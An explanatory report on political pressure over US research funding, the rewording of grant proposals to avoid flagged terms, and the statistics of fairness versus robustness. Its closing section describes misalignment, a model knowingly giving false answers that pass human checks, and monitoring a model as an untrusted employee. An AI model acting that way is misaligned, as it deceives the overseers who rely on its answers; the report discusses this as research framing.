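In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26. She had also ordered agencies to restore University of California grants in *Thakur v. Trump*. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The department's case rested on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced his decision. The memo warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later conceded that Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it. The day after the department finalized the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

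The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

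Judges appointed by Republican presidents were on both sides of the ruling. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and George H.W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018. The request was still pending in November.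 The government's appeal of the March injunction in the California case was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The dispute was about procurement, and there is no public evidence that any researcher lost a grant because of it. But a grant applicant could reasonably worry about using the same terms as a company the president calls "radical left".

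### Did opinion shift in late 2026?

The AI security incidents of 2026 did not produce a clear change in public opinion. In September, 64 percent of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. The poll had 1,074 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so the increase could easily be chance. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

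Rasmussen found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. That advantage may have little to do with AI, because Rasmussen also found Democrats ahead on national security and leading by 8 points in the race for Congress. Still, if Democrats campaign on AI, Republican voters could start to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

### Which field is the most partisan?

Misinformation research is the topic that most clearly divides both politicians and voters by party. Senior Republicans have attacked it as a way to censor conservatives, while senior Democrats have defended it, and NSF now has a written policy against funding work to combat misinformation. In a June 2023 Pew survey, 70 percent of Democrats but only 39 percent of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information online, even if that limited freedom of information. This 31-point gap is far larger than any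 gap on off switches or safety tests. However, the survey asked about restrictions rather than research, and the gap may have narrowed now that a Republican administration would impose the restrictions.

Fairness research is almost as partisan among politicians, as Trump's orders and Markey's bill show. Whether voters are divided is harder to judge, because "bias" can mean different things to the two parties. A Democrat may think of a lender that rejects Black applicants, while a Republican may think of Gemini's pictures.

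AI safety research is the least partisan of the three. Hostility to it comes mainly from the White House, the Pentagon's leaders and their allies. Republican voters and many elected Republicans do not share it. This is only partly reassuring for grant applicants, because the president's appointees now approve federal grants.

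## How do researchers reword proposals, and how common is it?

Scientists were rewording grants to avoid political trouble long before 2025. In 2003 congressional staff passed NIH a list of more than 250 grants on subjects such as sexuality and HIV. NIH reviewed them all and canceled none. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that about half of the researchers who answered a later survey had nonetheless removed "red flag" words from their titles and abstracts, often on a program officer's advice, and that 17 percent had dropped studies.

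Climate scientists did much the same during Trump's first term. The Daily Free Press reported that an NPR analysis found a 40 percent drop in the use of "climate change" in NSF grants in 2017. "Extreme weather" became slightly more common, according to GBH's *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017).

Nobody appears to have repeated the earlier survey since 2025, so most of the evidence on how often researchers now reword their grant proposals comes from counting words in public documents.

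### Lists, advice and software

Researchers often start rewording a proposal by consulting a list of terms to avoid. In 2025 professors at the University of Southern California and elsewhere passed around informal lists, the Spokesman-Recorder reported. Some applicants replaced the names of particular groups with "underserved" or "high-need", and some deleted whole lines about race or gender. The new words can be much vaguer. "Underserved" might mean rural, poor or uninsured, so a reviewer can't tell from it whom the researchers plan to recruit.

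The lists have become more reliable since then. *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding* (Spitalniak, 2026) reported that NIH, NSF and other agencies had disclosed in court which words they used to target grants. The website *US keywords* combines several federal lists and lets researchers check their own documents against them. One of its sources is a February 2026 report by minority staff on the Senate health committee, who interviewed NIH employees and listed the words that trigger extra scrutiny at NIH.

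Some institutions have automated the search. Shi, Oztekin and colleagues (2025), in *GrantCheck*, describe a tool that they built at UMass Chan Medical School. It works in four steps:

1. The program searches a proposal for 238 terms, most of them from the Senate staff's keyword list.
2. It copies each sentence that contains one of the terms into a table.
3. A language model suggests a replacement for each term.
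4. The program searches the suggestions for flagged words. If it finds one, it discards the suggestion and displays "No safe alternative found."

The school's faculty council and executive committee approved the list. It includes "vaccine hesitancy" and "vaccine uptake", which had recently appeared in canceled grants.

In a test on five documents, GrantCheck caught 16 of 22 flagged terms and raised no false alarms. It missed terms mainly when a proposal contained so many that the language model skipped some. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, caught 13 of the 22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A researcher without special software can therefore probably get similar help from an ordinary chatbot.

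Users approved of replacing "diversity" with "broad representation" and "equity" with "fair access", but they were less happy with replacing "women's health" with "midwifery health". A team that studies heart disease in women would have to change its project to fit that phrase, so a careless substitution can narrow the research.

GrantCheck flags every use of a listed term, including harmless technical ones, because its designers feared that the word alone could delay a proposal. This precaution is reasonable for a grant office, but it encourages researchers to delete words that no official would have objected to. The designers also plan to add a component that checks whether a proposal fits the administration's priorities, which would extend the tool from substituting words to reframing proposals. Researchers made 128 requests for access in the first month, which shows that they wanted to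 check their wording but not how many changed it.

Rewording a proposal helps only if it is screened by searching for particular words. *US keywords* reports that at the National Endowment for the Humanities, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, gave grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether they related "at all to DEI". A language model would probably still classify a project on "fair access" as one about equity.

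### Has AI research been relabeled?

There is mostly anecdotal evidence that researchers have relabeled fairness, AI safety or misinformation projects as robustness, reliability, trustworthiness or security. No one seems to have published a count, and even well-documented single cases are rare.

The most detailed case in computing concerns a journal article, not a grant. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (Hyrynsalmi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper on diversity in software engineering that European researchers submitted to a journal with an American publisher. The editor supported the paper but asked for changes because of Trump's order on DEI programs, which had no authority over what journals publish. One request was to replace "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy". The researchers declined and published the paper elsewhere.

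Replacing the social word "diversity" with the engineering word "accuracy" would have changed the sentence's claim. In the call-center study, "ensuring diversity" of recordings would mean including speakers of all four dialects, while "ensuring accuracy" could mean transcribing one dialect very well.

Hyrynsalmi and colleagues also describe GenderMag, a method for finding features of software that work worse for some users than for others. NSF rescinded two grants for it in 2025, a few weeks after approving the project's latest annual report. GenderMag's developers could accurately have presented it as a way to find usability faults or reach more customers. But the project has "gender" in its name and a long record of publications under that name, so a new abstract would have done little to hide its connection to gender.

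According to the same paper, some researchers changed direction after such cuts. Its evidence is a drop in Google Scholar results for papers on DEI in software engineering, from about 36,700 in 2024 to about 33,000 in 2025. Google Scholar gives only rough totals and adds many papers months after publication, so a 10 percent fall in the latest year is weak evidence.

Reframing is better documented in climate research. In March 2025, managers at the Agriculture Department's research division told staff to avoid submitting contracts that contained any of more than 100 words and phrases, Grist reported. Ethan Roberts, a union president at one of the division's laboratories, said scientists there would present a study of how weather affects a soybean disease as a study of the disease and how it behaves under certain conditions. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island,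 began writing "coastal resilience" instead of "climate" during Trump's first term and has continued to do so.

AI researchers could make the same kind of change, and it would be hard to detect. Robustness and security were established subjects well before 2025, and a team that studies hidden faults in language models may always have called its work security. More abstracts about robustness could mean that fairness researchers had relabeled their projects, or that more people were working on robustness. AI safety researchers had less reason to change their vocabulary, because "AI safety" was not on the Senate staff's list.

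*Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, the closest study of AI abstracts, compares 400 American and Chinese grant abstracts with papers that came out of the grants. Its American AI abstracts are from NSF grants that began between 2018 and 2024, before the reviews of grant wording, so it can't show how researchers responded to those reviews.

A useful study would follow the later awards of researchers who won NSF grants for fairness work before 2025 to see whether they still compare error rates between groups, whatever they now call the work.

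### Diversity language at NIH

The best-known measurement of rewording is a study of 17,701 abstracts of new NIH grants, published in December 2025 in The BMJ, a medical journal. Words reflecting "diversity language" became 25 percent less frequent between January 2024 and June 2025, according to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group.

The researchers searched for about 240 terms from news reports and advocates' lists. Campus Reform's *Study shows steep decline in 'diversity' wording in NIH grants* gives examples ranging from "intersectionality" and "allyship" to "race" and "stereotypes". The total therefore combines political vocabulary with ordinary medical description, since a doctor comparing how a drug works in patients of different races needs the word "race" whatever her politics.

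The monthly rate could also have fallen without any rewording, if NIH funded fewer projects on women's health or racial disparities.

Researchers compared 1,967 pairs of abstracts, each pair describing the same grant in 2024 and in 2025. Diversity words disappeared from the 2025 abstracts at ten times the rate of other words, used as a control.

The pairs are much stronger evidence because the project stays the same. A change in the kinds of projects NIH funds can't explain why a word disappeared from the description of a grant it had already funded. The control words also rule out routine editing, since a researcher who was only shortening or polishing an abstract would have no reason to drop "ethnicity" ten times as readily as the control words.

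The tenfold figure is only a ratio, however, and doesn't show what share of the diversity words people deleted. Xie and colleagues tracked 5,461 NIH grants whose 2024 summaries contained at least one of the roughly 235 terms that NIH's text-analysis tool later used. A year later, 39.7 percent of those grants had summaries with none of the terms. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 summaries (0.08 percent) had lost all of theirs.

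Whoever made the changes considered what the terms meant in context. The terms were removed from 40.6 percent of summaries that used them in the sense NIH was concerned about, but from 2.4 percent of summaries that used them only in an unrelated sense, such as "a minority of cells".

People who revised summaries often deleted a group's name and left the rest of the sentence. Xie and colleagues estimate that, in the revised summaries, this happened to 48 percent of sentences about groups that the 2025 orders and guidance singled out, such as Black or Hispanic people, and to 0.2 percent of sentences about comparison groups such as veterans, athletes and twins. A closer review of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group found that 49 had also changed a stated aim or another part of the plan that concerned the group.

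The wording changes have mostly lasted. A judge struck down NIH's directives in June 2025, but of 200 projects that had dropped a group's name and had a new summary by September 2026, only 3 used the name again.

Neither comparison includes grants that NIH terminated before they could receive a second summary. NIH terminated almost half of the grants that named sexual or gender minorities, though it may have reinstated many of them. The comparisons therefore probably miss some of the research under the most pressure.

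### The drop that came too early

The largest monthly change in the BMJ study is also the hardest to explain. Diversity words fell from 11.11 per 1,000 words in October 2024 to 5.42 in November, or from four or five words in a 400-word abstract to about two. Trump won the election on November 5 and did not take office until January. NIH usually takes many months to turn an application into an award, so most researchers funded that November had written their proposals well before the election.

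One possible explanation is that people edited the public record later. Xie and colleagues found that 23 percent of flagged summaries for NIH awards issued before Trump's inauguration had changed, compared with less than 1 percent of other summaries. Anyone who downloaded a November 2024 abstract the following summer might therefore have read a version edited that spring.

But later editing doesn't explain why the break comes between October and November. An official reviewing old awards in 2025 had no obvious reason to leave October's unchanged. The share of changed summaries is also too small to halve the rate on its own, and it was measured in continuing grants, whereas the BMJ researchers calculated their monthly rates from new ones.

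A seasonal change in the mix of grants is at least as likely an explanation. A group of awards from a program on minority health could raise one month's rate well above the next month's. The BMJ study covers only one autumn, so it can't show whether the rate also fell in November of other years.

The study's totals suggest that October was unusual. If January 2024 had been about as high as October, a 25 percent fall from that level would put June 2025 at roughly 8.3 words per 1,000, well above November's 5.42. Either October was a peak or the language partly recovered. Either way, the 51 percent drop is a poor measure of how researchers reacted to the election, though the evidence from the paired abstracts doesn't depend on it.

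### Climate and DEI language at NSF

Grist counted the NSF grants whose titles or abstracts mentioned "climate change" and found 889 in 2023 but only 148 in 2025. Grist called this a 77 percent fall, but the correct figure is 83 percent. The error may come from the article's chart, which measures change from 2021. If so, there were about 640 such grants in 2021.

The count isn't adjusted for changes in the total number of awards. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues report that NSF's funding fell by 25 percent. If the number of awards had fallen by as much, mentions of "climate change" would have dropped from 889 to about 670 without any change in subjects or vocabulary. The further drop to 148 would still be a fall of 78 percent, so smaller budgets can explain only a small part of the decline.

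Grist also found that "extreme weather" became more common as "climate change" disappeared, which suggests that some researchers swapped one for the other. However, the chart shows percentages, and a rare phrase can double while adding only a few dozen grants. Without the number of new "extreme weather" grants, it's impossible to tell how many of the 741 missing climate grants were funded under different wording. Grist says NSF also approved fewer climate projects.

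The longest data series comes from DeepAudit, the nonprofit whose figures for the Biden years do not match the Senate staff's count. The share of NSF awards containing at least one of DeepAudit's seven DEI terms rose from 2.9 percent in 1990 to 30.4 percent in 2020, according to an earlier version of the analysis in Marginal Revolution's *Increased politicization and homogeneity in NSF grants* (2021). The share reached 34 percent in 2022 and fell to 9 percent in 2025, the lowest since 2001, the Washington Free Beacon reported. Funding for these awards fell by 88 percent between 2021 and 2025, to $400 million.

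The fall is too large to be chance, but its meaning is unclear. A chemist who deletes a sentence about outreach has changed her abstract and perhaps her summer program, but her research is the same. The share containing such words would not fall to zero even if nobody wrote about DEI, because biologists measure the "diversity" of species and geologists study an "inclusion" in a crystal.

DeepAudit analyst Leif Rasmussen, who also carried out the earlier analysis, told the Washington Free Beacon that the underlying ideas may have been "hidden or rebranded". He plans to follow individual scientists to find out.

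Researchers seem to be avoiding more than recent jargon. The word "women" appeared in over 2 percent of abstracts in 1990, long before the vocabulary that the Senate staff objected to became common, but in fewer than 1 percent in 2025.

### Who or what changed the words?

At least five things could make a word rarer in grant abstracts, and the measurements differ in which of them they can rule out.

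| Possible cause | BMJ monthly rate | Same-grant comparisons at NIH | Grist's climate count | DeepAudit's share of NSF awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors reworded their abstracts | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Agency staff edited them or asked for edits | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Different projects won money | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
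| Agencies made fewer awards | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Language models changed everyone's style | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

None of the four shows whether authors or staff changed the wording. Economics working papers offer some separate evidence about authors, because economists post these drafts without any editing by government officials. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compared papers from American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with papers from those that rely on it less. After the word lists became public in early 2025, the share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more dependent universities.

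The fall also occurred in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which points to self-censorship. But about half of it came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, so some economists may have changed their topics as well as their words. The result is also smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers classify economists by their own university instead of by where the whole team works.

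NIH officials were involved in the rewording. March 2025 guidance told them to request a new application or progress report with "the DEI language removed" when a grant contained such language but didn't support DEI activities. Xie and colleagues can't tell who made each edit, but the timing fits a review by staff. Among flagged grants, 55 percent of those NIH renewed more than 90 days late lost every screen term, compared with 28 percent of those it renewed on time.

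NSF has asked for changes too. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that his team applied in late 2024 for a grant to study how the climate could affect farming in the Midwest. The proposal included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers, which made sense under Biden. NSF liked the project but asked the team to delete the line and confirm that it would talk to "all American farmers". The team did so, and NSF approved the grant in April 2025.

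Ford also rewords his proposals without being asked. He now writes "weather extremes" in them because a grant can decide whether a graduate student gets paid, although he says that leaving out climate change "feels dirty".

Changes in which projects receive money probably matter at least as much as rewording. NIH's official statistics can help estimate the size of each effect, because NIH uses software to assign projects to spending categories based on their text. Continuing projects whose summaries stopped naming any racial or ethnic group stayed in the minority health research category only 16 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for those with unchanged summaries.

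In the awards that Xie and colleagues studied, funding in that category fell by $554 million between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Projects that lost the category after dropping a group's name accounted for $125 million of the fall, or a little over a fifth. The awards that disappeared from the data were worth $265 million more than the new ones, accounting for nearly half. These proportions apply to a single category at NIH, but they suggest that a drop in vocabulary can reflect both rewording and lost research.

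### Did language models rewrite everyone's prose?

Scientists began writing with chatbots in the same years, so some old phrases might have disappeared for nonpolitical reasons. A study of the shift to chatbots, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, covered about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities and 131,000 public awards from NSF and NIH, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

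In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, which let them estimate what share of the sentences in a later abstract a language model had altered. That share rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two main groups, one with almost no sign of a model and another in which a model had altered roughly 10 to 15 percent of the sentences.

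Proposals that relied more on a language model were also more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. At NSF, awards with heavy use ranked about 5 percentile points lower for distinctiveness than awards with light use, and at NIH about 4 points lower. The similarity seems to involve ideas as well as style, because the model's rewrites of the 2021 abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals. This is a correlation, however, and a researcher in a hurry might both choose a safer topic and rely more on a language model.

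These findings make language models an unlikely cause of the missing words. Scientists were already using the models heavily in 2024, when almost no continuing NIH grant lost all its flagged terms. Proposals written with a model tend to resemble recent awards, and the awards of 2023 and 2024 were full of diversity language, so the models should have helped preserve it. A general change of style would also have removed the BMJ study's control words at about the same rate as the flagged terms.

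A language model is more likely to be a tool for rewording proposals than the reason researchers reword them. An applicant can give a chatbot a list of keywords and ask for a version of the proposal without them, which is roughly what GrantCheck does. But NIH said in July 2025 that it won't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, which limits how much applicants can rely on these tools.

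Qian and colleagues' data could help show who removes flagged words, although they did not count those words themselves. They have the abstracts of both successful and unsuccessful proposals that researchers at the two universities submitted between 2021 and 2025. If a researcher used "equity" in a 2023 proposal and avoided it in a similar one in 2025, the researcher probably made the change. If the word was in the 2025 submission but not in the published award, it was removed during the agency's review.

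## What is lost when fairness, safety or misinformation work is restated as robustness, reliability or security?

Relabeling a project loses little if researchers would measure the same things under either label. This is sometimes true in fairness research, and simple algebra shows when. In AI safety and misinformation research, it depends mostly on whether there is an attacker and whether someone has to judge what is true.

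### Parity, equalized odds and worst-group accuracy

Suppose software makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, such as whether to select a job applicant. Let Ŷ be the decision (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y the correct decision (1 if the applicant is qualified) and A the applicant's group (0 or 1). Pr(… | …) is the share of people for whom the statement before the bar is true, among those who fit the description after it.

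Under *demographic parity*, the software selects the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, rejected this measure and proposed *equalized odds*, a comparison between people who have the same correct answer:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 1, this means that qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in both groups. This chance is the software's true positive rate, or *sensitivity*. With y = 0, it means that unqualified applicants also have the same chance of being selected in both groups, which is the false positive rate. (*Specificity* is the share of unqualified applicants whom the software rejects.) Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, that keeps only the condition for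 qualified applicants.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy for whichever group the software serves worst:

minimum over groups g of Pr(Ŷ = Y | A = g)

It is closely related to a quantity in two papers with an author in common. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wanted to keep down the average error, or *loss*, of the group with the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, had the same aim. In symbols, both want to minimize

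R(θ) = maximum over groups g of E[ℓ(θ) | g]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and E[ℓ(θ) | g] for its average loss on group g. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the group with the highest loss is the one with the lowest accuracy. Hashimoto and colleagues present this goal as fairness, and Sagawa and colleagues mainly as robustness.

### A fault that both audits find

Suppose the call-center software gets the address right for 95 percent of 9,000 speakers of a common dialect, but for only 70 percent of 1,000 speakers of a rare one. Its overall accuracy is still 92.5 percent (8,550 plus 700 correct addresses out of 10,000), but speakers of the rare dialect make 10 percent of the calls and experience 40 percent of the errors (300 out of 750).

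A fairness auditor would compare the dialects and report a 25-point gap in accuracy. A robustness auditor might ask what happens when the mix of callers changes. Accuracy falls from 95 percent when speakers of the rare dialect make none of the calls to 82.5 percent when they make half and 70 percent when they make all of them. The worst possible mix always consists entirely of the worst-served group, so the worst-group accuracy measures robustness to a change in the population. Both auditors have found the same fault, and both could recommend recording more speakers of the rare dialect.

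Hashimoto and colleagues open with the example of speech recognition that fails on minority accents. They define unfairness as high overall accuracy combined with low accuracy for a minority, and address it with a robustness technique that gives extra weight to the examples the model gets most wrong. The technique doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. A researcher could therefore train a fairer model without naming any group in the proposal. But to show that the model had improved for a minority, she would need to know who belonged to it.

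The mathematics doesn't depend on whether the groups consist of people. Sagawa and colleagues tested their method by training models to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8 percent accuracy overall but 41.1 percent in the worst combination of gender and hair color. Their method, together with stronger limits on how closely the model could fit its training data, raised the worst-group accuracy to 86.7 percent while lowering overall accuracy by about one point. They got a similar improvement on pictures of water birds and land birds, where ordinary models had relied on the background. "Robustness" therefore accurately describes the work on gender, but it would equally describe a project that studied only birds.

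Some newer research supports treating the two goals together. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) tested different mixes of training data and found that models with higher average accuracy across groups also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) argues that when a fairness method seems to improve accuracy, the cause can be that it corrected a sample with the wrong proportions of each group. There are statistical reasons to correct such a sample, regardless of one's politics.

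The two goals still differ, because a fairness auditor may want equal accuracy across groups, while a robustness auditor wants the lowest group's accuracy to be high. Software that gets 70 percent of addresses right for everyone has no gap, but nobody is better off than before and most callers are worse off. Software that gets 97 percent right for most callers and 88 percent for speakers of the rare dialect still has a gap, but it serves those speakers much better. In this case, robustness is arguably the better target.

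The 25-point gap may also come from poor phone lines rather than dialect. Suppose the software gets every address right on a clear line and half of them on a bad one, whatever the dialect. If 10 percent of common-dialect calls and 60 percent of rare-dialect calls come over bad lines, the results are again 95 and 70 percent. The team would then need to improve how the software handles noise, and new recordings of the dialect would not help. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn about this sort of mistake in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* and recommend adjusting for such differences before drawing conclusions. That adjustment requires a record of both dialect and line quality, so a team that stopped recording dialect could no longer tell the two explanations apart.

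Worst-group accuracy also becomes unstable when there are many small groups, since one of them is likely to score badly by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests using several of the worst groups instead of only one.

### A gap that only one audit finds

Suppose hiring software assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In Group 0, 600 applicants are qualified, and in Group 1, 300 are. The software has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity in both groups.

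| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 540 | 270 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 40 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 93% | 79% |

A robustness auditor would find nothing wrong, because the software is equally accurate for both groups, for qualified and unqualified people, and for any mixture of them. It also satisfies equalized odds exactly. But an auditor who checks demographic parity would report a 24-point gap.

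The gap follows from the arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that is qualified (its *base rate*), the selection rate is p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate. When both groups have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, the difference between their selection rates is

(p₀ − p₁) × (sensitivity − false positive rate) = (0.6 − 0.3) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that software that satisfies equalized odds can also satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates are equal or if qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones. The second condition would make the software useless.

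People who don't consider the gap a fault can point out that perfect software would have a larger one, because it would select exactly the qualified applicants, 60 percent of Group 0 and 30 percent of Group 1. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, partly because it would rule out a flawless prediction. In this example, to select the same total of 920 people at equal rates, an employer would have to take 460 from each group, rejecting at least 140 qualified people in Group 0 and accepting at least 160 unqualified people in Group 1. Hardt and colleagues add that parity doesn't guarantee fairness, because an employer could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other.

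People who do consider it a fault often doubt that the "qualified" label is accurate. Suppose the label records whether human interviewers approved of an applicant, and they wrongly turned down 200 capable people in Group 1, so that the group had 500 qualified applicants, not 300. If the software selects 10 percent of those 200, as it does with other people whom interviewers rejected, it finds 20 of them, which brings its total to 290 out of 500. Its real sensitivity in Group 1 is then 58 percent, but an auditor who trusts the interviewers' labels would still report 90 percent. The selection rates don't prove that anything is wrong, but they may be the only warning sign in the data. Bargh and colleagues make the related point that measuring parity requires no record of the correct answers, and that past hiring decisions are a doubtful source of them.

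Others accept the labels and still object, because they think an employer should help to offset unequal schooling instead of passing on its effects. Better data won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people owe each other. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains a common convention, taken from the four-fifths rule in employment discrimination law, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favored group's is evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 34 to 58, or 59 percent, which would justify an investigation but doesn't show why the rates differ.

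The last row of the table gives grounds for a third complaint. A selected applicant is qualified 93 percent of the time in Group 0 but only 79 percent of the time in Group 1, so an employer has a reason to be more suspicious of people selected from Group 1. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this sort of conflict is almost unavoidable for scores that estimate how likely a person is to have some property, such as being rearrested. A fair score should mean the same probability in each group, and people with the same actual outcome should get the same average score whichever group they belong to. No scoring method can meet both requirements unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Any realistic system is therefore open to a reasonable accusation of bias, and someone has to decide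 which accusation matters most.

A robustness proposal can leave out that decision, which a fairness proposal has to address. Leaving it out could suit both the funder and the applicant, but the 24-point gap then goes unmeasured.

Using a different kind of robustness doesn't help much. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025) treats bias as a lack of robustness to changes in a sensitive feature, such as an applicant's recorded sex. Like the test with paired loan applications, this approach is good at finding direct discrimination, but software that never uses the applicant's group would pass and could still produce the 24-point gap.

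### Does training against attacks reduce the gap?

Engineers often make a model robust by *adversarial training*, in which they slightly alter training examples to provoke mistakes and teach the model to resist them. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested whether this also makes a model fairer. They used 45,222 records from a standard dataset to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The models didn't receive a person's sex, but an ordinary neural network still predicted high earnings for men more often than for women, by 18.6 percentage points.

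Adversarial training made the network more robust. Under attack, it was 11 points more accurate than the ordinary network, on a measure that gives high and low earners equal weight. The training also prevented most of the increase in the gap that the attack would otherwise have caused. But with unaltered data the gap was 18.3 points, almost the same as before.

Rivas and Frank then set an explicit limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. Under attack, this cut the gap in predictions from 18.9 to 9.6 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points. It also reversed a different gap. The network had been about 10 points more likely to recognize a high earner who was a man, and it became about 10 points more likely to recognize one who was a woman. The study covers one dataset and only three repetitions, but the main result makes sense because the training procedure had not been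 designed to close the gap.

Robustness and fairness can also conflict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reviews evidence that adversarial training can make accuracy more uneven across the categories a model recognizes, and that some fairness methods leave underrepresented groups more exposed to attack. Funders therefore can't assume that robustness research will also improve fairness.

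### Security assumes an attacker, and reliability a specification

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resistance to deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message that arrives garbled. If noise on the line damaged the message, the recipient can detect this with a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message. If an enemy changed it, a checksum is useless because the enemy can calculate a new one, so the sender and recipient need a secret key. A security researcher starts with something worth protecting, an adversary, and a weakness that the adversary could exploit.

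Reliability requires a *specification*, a statement of what the system is supposed to do, though it doesn't require an attacker. Without a specification, nobody can say what counts as a failure. A system can follow a bad specification perfectly and still do harm.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition can work flawlessly and still be used to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but planes fly safely because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Like reliability engineers, AI safety researchers can mistake reliability for safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended.

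Much AI safety research fits the engineering labels well. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that work on noisy inputs, unfamiliar conditions and adversarial attacks closely resembles what engineers already do in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. To see which questions fit less well, it helps to ask who, if anyone, means harm. A Google DeepMind team, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses this question to describe four kinds of risk:

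- *Misuse*: a person uses the system to do harm, such as a hacker who attacks a power grid. This fits security almost perfectly.
- *Mistakes*: the system does harm without knowing that its actions will have that effect. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know that the line needed maintenance. This fits reliability.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, in a broad sense of "knowingly". It might give false answers that are convincing enough to survive human checks. No outsider is attacking, and a test based on those checks would record a success.
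- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, companies or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault. Neither label has an obvious place for this.

Misalignment is the hardest case for an applicant, because only part of the work can count as security. Shah and colleagues recommend two lines of defense. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue the wrong goal, which has no equivalent in ordinary computer security. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat a powerful model like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring, using methods borrowed from computer security.

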